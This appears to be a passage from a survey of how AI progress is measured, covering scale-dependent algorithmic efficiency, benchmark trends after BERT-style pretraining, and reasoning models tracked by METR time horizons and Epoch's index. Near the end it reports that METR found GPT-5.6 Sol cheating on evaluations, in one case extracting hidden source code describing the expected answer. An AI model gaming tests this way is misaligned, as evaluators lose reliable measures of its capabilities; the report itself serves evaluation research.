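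| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,290× |

The gain grows as C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or roughly the cube root of compute, so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase. If the two networks had the same exponent and differed only in A, the last column would have the same number in every row. The old-style and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements give about the same gain at any scale.

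### One transition behind a smooth curve

These curves, extended to the compute of 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² operations), account for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing data against model size | 3.7× | 16% |
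| Everything else they count | 2.6× | 12% |

The rebalancing corrected earlier advice about how to use additional compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of it into larger models and little into more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow about equally. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a gain from rebalancing of only 1.2× at 10²⁰ operations, where the older advice was almost right, and about 7× at 10²³. These estimates assume that developers followed the older advice, which is uncertain for many models.

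So 88% of the reconstructed gain comes from two changes whose value rises with compute. The compute used for notable models grew by about 4.1× a year. At that pace, the old-style transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by about 59% a year, which looks like the required compute halving every 18 months, even without any new inventions. A fit with a single yearly rate, like that of Ho and colleagues, spreads the initial saving and this later growth over the whole period, producing a smooth exponential.

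Steven Byrnes (2026) illustrates this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with an imaginary history in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025. If the transformer's lead is ten times larger at 2025 scale, the usual method gives a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms did not change. He concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact, and that other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than 10×.

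Estimates of efficiency growth depend just as much on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers of the same size it stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero.

This means that the trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency are not independent. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing but still extends the efficiency trend is counting on gains that came from the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the effect from an earlier version of the Gundlach figures. The halving time is about 7 months if compute grows as it did from 2017 to 2025, and about 13 months if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸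 operations. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch to transformers.

Progress at fixed compute might slow, but Forethought notes that a larger scale might also make new methods worthwhile that nobody can recognise at today's scale. Past progress at fixed compute is therefore a weak guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. The transformer, for example, looked less impressive in small tests than it later proved to be.

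### Selection in the published record

Ho and colleagues rely on results that developers chose to produce, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort the rate badly. The formula assumes that everyone in a given year has equally good methods. If one laboratory has better methods than its rivals and therefore uses less data, its model combines a small dataset with a low loss, and the fit underestimates β, the effect of data. The yearly rate of progress is a time coefficient divided by β, so the rate comes out too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the rate comes out too low.

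Whitfill tested this by simulation, using the real dataset sizes and dates. When true progress was 45% a year, the fitted estimate was 93% if better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% if they tended to be used with more (+0.5). He thinks the direction of the error is hard to know in advance. But β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04, so as a first pass he suggests that they overstate progress ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months.

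That is probably too strong. Ho and colleagues' preferred fit sets the floor of the loss at zero, while estimates from the experiments put it well above zero. Leaving out the floor shrinks the fitted β and time coefficient by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes. Some of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37 therefore comes from how the floor is treated, not from the rate of progress. Whitfill himself warns that the two results could differ for many reasons.

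Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He still guesses that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but his guess covers more than the 2024 estimate, including training after pretraining.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used another method, estimating rates of progress from models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The rates varied widely, and there was too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

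### How much of the gain is data

The 2024 estimate also counts better training data as better methods, because its formula does not separate the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated them by training public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, in every combination. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12× and the newer designs 3.7×. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Newer designs alone improved it by only about 24% a year, but all of the designs were transformers, so the comparison excludes any gain from the switch from recurrent networks.

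Patel and Han caution that their models were small and that careful data selection may matter less in large ones. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that counting operations doesn't measure.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, or a halving every nine months, close to the well-known eight-month figure for algorithmic progress. Byrnes guesses that 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips and 8× from better data. If these rough numbers are right, a rate that looks like algorithmic progress can come mostly from other sources.

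### Beyond the tested scale

The weakest point in Gundlach and colleagues' work is that their conclusions go far beyond their experiments. They trained no LSTM with more than about 10¹⁷ operations, but extended the curves to 10²² and beyond. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

The total of 3,360× is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% either way, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. Without fixing the curves at a measured point, the range was 17× to 2.16 million×. The total also differs between versions, and a 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all of these tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the totals.

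The estimate of the LSTM's exponent might also be too low. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. But their training passages were only 128 tokens long, and transformers probably gain more from longer ones, so the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage.

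The scale-dependent gains don't explain everything either. Gundlach and colleagues say they fall short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. The shortfall is larger if both estimates cover the same period, because the 22,000× covers the nine years from 2014, while the 3,360× covers the eleven years from 2012. With a doubling every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000×, or 28 times what the experiments account for. Epoch AI adds that models improved during the year before its article although training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

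Training a larger LSTM would be a direct test. At 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted curves predict a loss of about 4.0 for the LSTM and 3.4 for the old-style transformer. Patel and Han trained many transformers at up to that scale, so that much computation is feasible, though an LSTM would take much longer to train because it has to read its text in order.

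## Language benchmarks after the turn to self-supervised pretraining

Predicting Wikipedia text well has little practical value by itself, but in 2018 researchers showed that a network trained to predict words was an excellent starting point for other tasks, such as answering questions or finding names in a text. In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns to predict hidden or following parts of unlabelled text, then adapts to a particular task. The gain from this method equalled a few months of progress at the old rate on the best-known question-answering test, and more than six years on a name-finding test from 2003.

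### One model for each task

Until 2018 researchers usually built a separate model for each language task and trained it on hand-labelled examples. Most of these models shared only a table of word vectors, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers learned from unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Such a table cannot distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money, because each spelling has only one list.

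Pretraining only the word vectors already helped a great deal. Ma and Hovy (2016), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, trained a network for named entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying the names in a text. It scored 80.8 with randomly initialized word vectors and 91.2 with public vectors pretrained on unlabelled text. Unlabelled text was therefore already producing gains before 2018, which makes the start of this transition hard to date.

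Those scores are F1, which combines precision p, the share of the marked names that are correct, with recall r, the share of the names in the text that the system finds:

**F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)**

If a text contains 100 names and a system marks 80, of which 60 are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.667, or 66.7 on the usual 100-point scale.

### ELMo, GPT and BERT

Early in 2018, Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained a pair of LSTMs on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and one to predict the previous word. ELMo gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" gets a different list when it means a riverbank than when it means a financial institution. They then froze the LSTMs and fed these lists into existing models, which otherwise stayed the same.

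| Task | Previous record | Model without ELMo | Same model with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Working out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Matching expressions that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Named entity recognition | 91.9 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
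| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

Adding ELMo improved the model used for each of the six tasks, but on five of them the record rose by less than the model's score. On question answering, the model gained 4.7 points while the record rose by 1.4, because other teams had been making progress by other means. *Contextual Word Representations*, an introduction to the subject, notes that one idea rarely helps on so many tasks. That breadth is better evidence of a new driver of progress than any single gain in the table.

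OpenAI's GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next word, followed in June. OpenAI then trained the whole network further on each task's labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning, rather than attaching it to separate task models. In October, Google's *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) combined fine-tuning with a different way of pretraining, in which the network sees the words on both sides of the one it has to predict.

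### A worked example: hidden words, then questions

BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, which is about two in the sentence "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 for isolating radium". If it picks "second" and "radium", it usually replaces each with a blank, and the network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary for both positions. If "second" gets 0.6 and "radium" gets 0.3, the loss is the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.3, or 0.86. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss.

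To predict the hidden word "second" in "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911", a model that reads from left to right can use only "Marie Curie won her". BERT can also use "Nobel Prize in 1911", which helps a lot. Nobody has to label the training text by hand, since it already contains the right answers. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia.

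Later tasks contain no blanks, so a network trained only on blanks would be poorly prepared for them. The procedure therefore replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens with blanks, swaps 10% for random words, and leaves 10% unchanged. The network must predict the original word in all three cases.

To fine-tune BERT for question answering, the researchers give it a question and a passage together. Suppose the question is "When did Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" and the passage is the sentence above. The pretrained network produces a list of numbers Tᵢ for each word i. The only new weights are two more lists, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

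**P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)**

and the formula for the end is the same with E. The network's answer is the stretch from i to j with the highest S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. With invented scores:

| Candidate | Start score | End score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| in 1911 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 1911 for isolating radium | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of such questions raises the probabilities of the correct start and end. It adjusts all of the network's weights, not just S and E. Starting from the pretrained network, this takes about half an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

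Devlin and colleagues also trained a version of BERT that read only from left to right, like GPT, on the same data. It scored 77.8 on question answering, against 87.9 for a version that used the context on both sides of each word. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another also rose steadily with model size, from 77.9% with three layers to 86.6% with 24.

### SQuAD: a few months ahead

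SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a stretch of the passage, and F1 measures how closely the words in a system's answer match those in a human answer. Answering "in 1911" when the human answer is "1911" would score 67 out of 100. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues reported in *SQuAD* (2016) that their own model scored 51.0 and people scored 86.8.

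Teams had to submit their programs to Stanford, which ran them on hidden questions and published dated scores.

| Date | Best F1 so far | System |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 70.7 | Match-LSTM |
| 1 November 2016 | 80.4 | Dynamic Coattention Networks |
| July 2017 | 85.3 | Interactive AoA Reader |
| November 2017 | 87.4 | A model with ELMo |
| July 2018 | 90.5 | QANet |
| 26 September 2018 | 91.7 | nlnet |
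| 5 October 2018 | 93.2 | BERT |
| May 2019 | 95.1 | XLNet |
| July 2021 | 95.7 | ANNA |

The first few months mostly reflect how quickly teams can improve on a new test, so November 2016 is a better starting point for the old trend. From then until late September 2018, the record rose by 5.9 points a year. Nine days later, BERT raised it by 1.5 points, which put it 0.2 years ahead of that trend. The jump is 0.4 years when measured on the logarithm of the error (100 minus F1) and 0.7 years on the reciprocal of the error.

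*Contextual Word Representations* (2019) reports that BERT cut the error on this test by 45% relative to ELMo. Other teams had already made about three-quarters of that gain in the months between the two models, so BERT cut the error by 18% relative to the previous record.

A forecaster who extended the logarithmic trend from September 2018 would have predicted 93.8 for May 2019, but the record was 95.1. After that, progress nearly stopped. By July 2021 the record was about 16 months behind that trend, probably because few clear errors remained to fix.

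The leaderboard lists human performance as 91.2, while the original paper reported 86.8. By the lower figure, a system using ELMo exceeded human performance in November 2017. By the higher one, Microsoft's nlnet did so nine days before BERT. Either way, the old mix of methods reached human level on this test without BERT.

### Entity recognition and parsing: years ahead

The standard test of entity recognition, CoNLL-2003, uses Reuters news from 1996. Ma and Hovy list earlier results, and NLP-progress' *Named entity recognition*, a public list of best scores, continues the series. The best score was 88.8 in 2003, 90.9 in 2009 and 91.2 in 2016. The 2016 score came from Ma and Hovy's neural network, which beat a system with many hand-made features by 0.01 points. The switch from hand-made features to deep learning did not change the trend on this test.

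After pretraining, results in constituency parsing moved ahead of their earlier trend. The test asks a system to work out the grammatical structure of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The best parser scored 92.1 in 2006, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' list *Parsing (State of the art)*, and 94.7 in 2017, according to NLP-progress' *Constituency parsing*. The table shows how many years ahead of the earlier trend the later results were.

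| Test and old trend | System | F1 | Raw error | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, 2003 to 2016 (0.19 points a year) | ELMo, 2018 | 92.2 | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| | BERT, 2018 | 92.8 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| | LUKE, 2020 | 94.3 | 12.4 | 18.9 |
| Parsing, 2006 to 2017 (0.23 points a year) | Parser with ELMo, 2018 | 95.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| | Parser with XLNet, 2019 | 96.3 | 5.2 | 8.5 |

Both trends became steeper, and in both the lead built up over several results rather than in one large step. For named entity recognition, it is also unclear when the steeper trend began, because a system that used a pretrained language model had already reached 91.9 in 2017.

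BERT cut errors in entity recognition by 18% relative to the 2016 record, the same proportion as on SQuAD. At the earlier rates of progress, that reduction would have taken five months on SQuAD and more than ten years on entity recognition. Most of this difference comes from how fast each field was moving before BERT. The estimate also depends on the period used to measure the earlier rate. The entity recognition record rose by only 0.3 points between 2009 and 2016, and at that rate BERT was about 34 years early on raw error.

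Pretraining improved parsing more than the record scores suggest, because the 2017 record came from several models combined. The single parser in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018) scored 93.6 with no outside data and 95.1 after ELMo was added. ELMo thus removed about a quarter of the parser's errors, although the record rose by only half a point. In *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training* (2018), replacing ELMo with BERT in much the same parser removed another tenth of the errors on development data.

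### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2018 researchers wanted one score for general language understanding. In April Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, which averages results on nine tasks, such as judging grammar and spotting paraphrases. A year later they released SuperGLUE, which had harder tasks and an estimate of human performance. GLUE had no such estimate until Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman published one in 2019. Both estimates are based largely on paid crowd workers' answers.

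| Test | Date | System | Score | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 87.1 |
| GLUE | October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| GLUE | July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | BERT with extra training data | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| SuperGLUE | October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| SuperGLUE | January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | 89.8 |

Systems passed the human estimate on GLUE about 15 months after the benchmark's release, and on SuperGLUE after about 20 months. Nangia and Bowman called their human estimate for GLUE conservative because their workers had only brief training on each task.

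BERT's apparently large gain of 7.7 points on GLUE can't be compared with a trend from before pretraining, because the benchmark was only six months old and had included pretrained systems from the beginning. Devlin and colleagues give the best earlier result on each component task, and those results average 74.0, against 75.1 for GPT and 82.1 for BERT (all three averages leave out one faulty task). This single earlier point isn't enough to calculate a rate of progress, but it does show that GPT improved only modestly on the older specialised systems, which beat it on four of the eight tasks.

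SuperGLUE is even less suitable for measuring a break. Its designers chose tasks that were hard for existing systems but easy for people, so the low starting score was partly their choice. The rise from 71.5 to 88.9 in five months shows how fast pretrained models were improving in 2019, but it cannot be compared with the pace before 2018.

### Shortcuts in the data

High scores on these tests did not always mean that a system could do the task. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages without changing the right answer, and the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36. Many of the systems had apparently learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

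In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the answer could sometimes be predicted from the second sentence alone. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier could label 67% of the items in one such dataset correctly without seeing the first sentence, compared with about a third by guessing. Crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often used words like "nobody", and the classifier learned to associate those words with contradiction.

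BERT relied on shortcuts too. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". It nearly always wrongly judged that the second followed from the first, apparently because every word in the second also appeared in the first.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a new version of Stanford's SQuAD benchmark. It added over 50,000 questions with no answer, because systems tended to guess when a passage did not contain the answer. One model with ELMo scored 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one. BERT raised the record on the new test from 78.0 to 83.1 in November 2018, and by March 2019, less than ten months after the test's release, a system built on BERT had passed the human score of 89.5.

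Shortcuts inflate benchmark scores more clearly than they inflate the rate of improvement. The 16 systems Jia and Liang tested all came before BERT, so older scores were too high as well. Shortcuts would exaggerate progress only if newer systems relied on them more than older ones did, and evidence from entity recognition suggests the opposite.

For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 in the same style as the 1996 test. They trained more than 20 models on the original data and scored them on both sets. An LSTM with fixed word vectors lost between 7% and 20% of its score on the new articles, depending on the version, while large pretrained transformers such as RoBERTa lost nothing. Across all the models, each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 2.7 points on the new one, so scores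 on the old test understated progress on current news. Part of the pretrained models' advantage came from newer pretraining text, which familiarized them with more recent names.

Wrong labels also hid some of the gains. About 5% of the sentences in the old test needed correction. On a corrected version, ELMo's lead over Ma and Hovy's network grows from 1.0 to 1.6 points, according to NLP-progress. When Liu and Ritter relabelled the original articles, they agreed with the official labels at an F1 of only 95.5. The best system had reached 94.6 by 2021, so it had almost no room left to improve. *CoNLL#* (2024) adds that the test covers only a few news topics from one short period, and argues that a gain in F1 is a poor measure of general progress on the task.

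### GPT-3 and the end of the old series

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They tested it on tasks such as translation and arithmetic without fine-tuning its weights for each one. They described the task in the prompt, usually with a few solved examples, and GPT-3 continued the text.

Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from building an application for each purpose to a general-purpose technology that users configure. On the old tests it looked like a step backwards:

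| Test | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 93.0 |

GPT-3's score of 69.8 would have been just short of the record on Stanford's leaderboard in June 2018, so GPT-3 entered the series about two years behind. Neural translation also started out below the older method, but the new systems soon took the lead in the same series. In question answering, the leading systems moved to other tests. GPT-3's score and those of fine-tuned systems measure different abilities, because the fine-tuned systems learned from tens of thousands of labelled questions and GPT-3 had only a handful. GPT-3's score measures how well a model does a task it wasn't trained for.

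Researchers built tests for that ability. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 got 44% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Like GLUE, MMLU started with the new kind of system, so it had no earlier trend. The records on both versions of SQuAD date from the summer of 2021, and by then a further gain on either would have been weak evidence about the systems most people were interested in.

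In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation predicts progress fairly well on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly on tasks it cannot do at all. His example is a 2016 list by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which includes neither question answering nor reading comprehension. He also criticises economists who assumed AI would remain a better version of 2010s supervised learning, an assumption that unsupervised training overturned.

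Reading comprehension is a weak example for his case. SQuAD came out in the same year as Ng's list, the record score on it rose from 51 to 80 within months, and anyone who extended the later trend would have forecast the 2019 scores fairly well. His argument fits GPT-3 better, because in 2017 there was no established series for performing a new task from a description, and so no trend for a forecaster to extend. On the tests that existed before 2018, the aggregate trend continued or became steeper after pretraining, until few real errors remained. After 2020 the measure of progress changed, and the old series cannot show whether overall progress sped up or slowed down.

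## Reasoning models since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. When pretraining replaced specialised language models, researchers could not tell from the old benchmarks how overall progress changed. By the time reasoning models spread, researchers were building measures that cover many kinds of model, so forecasters can track, almost model by model, how this transition affects the overall trend.

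### How the training works

Language models already did better when a prompt asked them to work step by step. Developers then began training them to do it well. They give a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer, such as the sum of all whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The model writes perhaps 16 attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, 2318. An attempt that counts multiples of 15 twice, for example, reaches 2633 and is marked wrong. If five attempts are correct, training makes the steps in those five more likely and the steps in the other eleven less likely. For code, automatic tests replace the known answer.

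Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, so developers can also use more compute on each question. The effects of the training and the extra compute are hard to separate. Epoch AI points out that longer thinking, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

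**p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, the model has a 73% chance on a 15-minute task and a 27% chance on a four-hour one. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

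In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured some models again.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

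From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet the time horizon doubled about every 174 days, and from there to Claude Opus 4.5 about every 113 days. METR's fitted trends, which use more models, give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of 3.6×, 6.9× and 17× a year. Because these periods overlap, the rates understate the difference between earlier and recent growth. They also depend on the tasks used. With the smaller task set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

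Some forecasters had expected a bigger change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning so fast. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. He estimated that progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

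### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, because most of them are useful for only a year or two. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))**

A model with a capability of 2.0 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. The fit places two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The published index rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

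Every estimate of the change in pace shows faster progress after 2024, but they differ on the date and the size:

| Measure | How the estimate divides the data | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3× |
| Epoch index | Break in April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9× |
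| Original index in the Rosetta paper | Break in April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95× |
| METR horizon | Possible break in 2024 | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 1.75× |
| METR horizon | Break in October 2024 | | | 1.4× |

The first, second and last rows come from Epoch AI, which warns that index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It describes both breaks as roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models.

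However, April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. The best non-reasoning models barely improved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024. Over the following year they gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Reasoning models gained only slightly more, 14 points a year, so something else was probably speeding up progress as well. But GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130, and a lower starting point would spread the gain more evenly over the two years.

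### The size of the jump

The index record was 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 twelve weeks later. The jump size depends on which old rate we use:

| Old rate | Jump with o1-mini | Lead over the old trend in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year (records from March 2023 to June 2024) | 2.0 years | 8.9 years |
| 6 points a year (all record non-reasoning models) | 0.9 years | 3.4 years |
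| 8 points a year (before the April 2024 break) | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |

The index therefore shows a small step, well below AlexNet's three to six years, and a steeper slope, which matters more. If o1-mini's true value is at the bottom of its 90% interval, the step is only about a quarter of a year at the middle rate.

A forecaster who saw this in late 2024 would have had good reason to treat o1-mini as a modest one-off gain. Five months later GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored one point higher than o1-mini. By then the larger o1 was five points ahead of GPT-4.5.

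### Did capabilities accelerate?

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tests for acceleration by comparing forecasts from eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether the curves' ranking changed when they dropped observations or defined the record differently.

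| Measure | What it tests | Sign of acceleration since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Strong |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Software tasks of different lengths | Strong |
| Combined maths index | School, olympiad and research-level problems | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing working code in five attempts, with no outside tools | None, since a single straight line fits best |

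On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Nobody could have fitted the line for reasoning models before September 2024, so this method describes the transition well but would not have predicted it.

Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as two straight lines on each measure, and the study cannot determine which is right. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts because two straight lines imply a steady new pace, while a hyperbola implies that progress keeps speeding up.

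WeirdML V2 may be an exception because developers have not trained models for its unusual restrictions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks. The three measures that accelerated are weighted heavily towards programming and maths, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, doubts that reinforcement learning caused most of the bend in METR's series, although he works with the researchers who produce it. He suspects that the test tasks have come to resemble the training tasks, since both need automatic checking. The harder tasks may also favour AI, for example by letting it call the scoring program many times. And with about 20 useful data points, the bend could be luck. He does accept that progress sped up on the kind of task METR measures. Pretraining,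 in his view, improves all abilities together, while training afterwards improves whatever developers choose to target.

Later evidence supports that distinction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models kept improving exponentially on checkable tasks but were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Even there, the best models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

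### The measures in late 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent horizons in its original series by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved most of the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

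Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, growth would have reached 16 hours in mid-April at the 89-day doubling time, or in mid-June at the 131-day doubling time. The warning came between those dates, which suggests that growth had not slowed much.

In June, METR (2026) could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

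The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The index has no comparable ceiling yet. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini reaches 164.6 in September 2026, so the record was still close to the new trend two years after the transition. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led in November. Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard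 for an employee.

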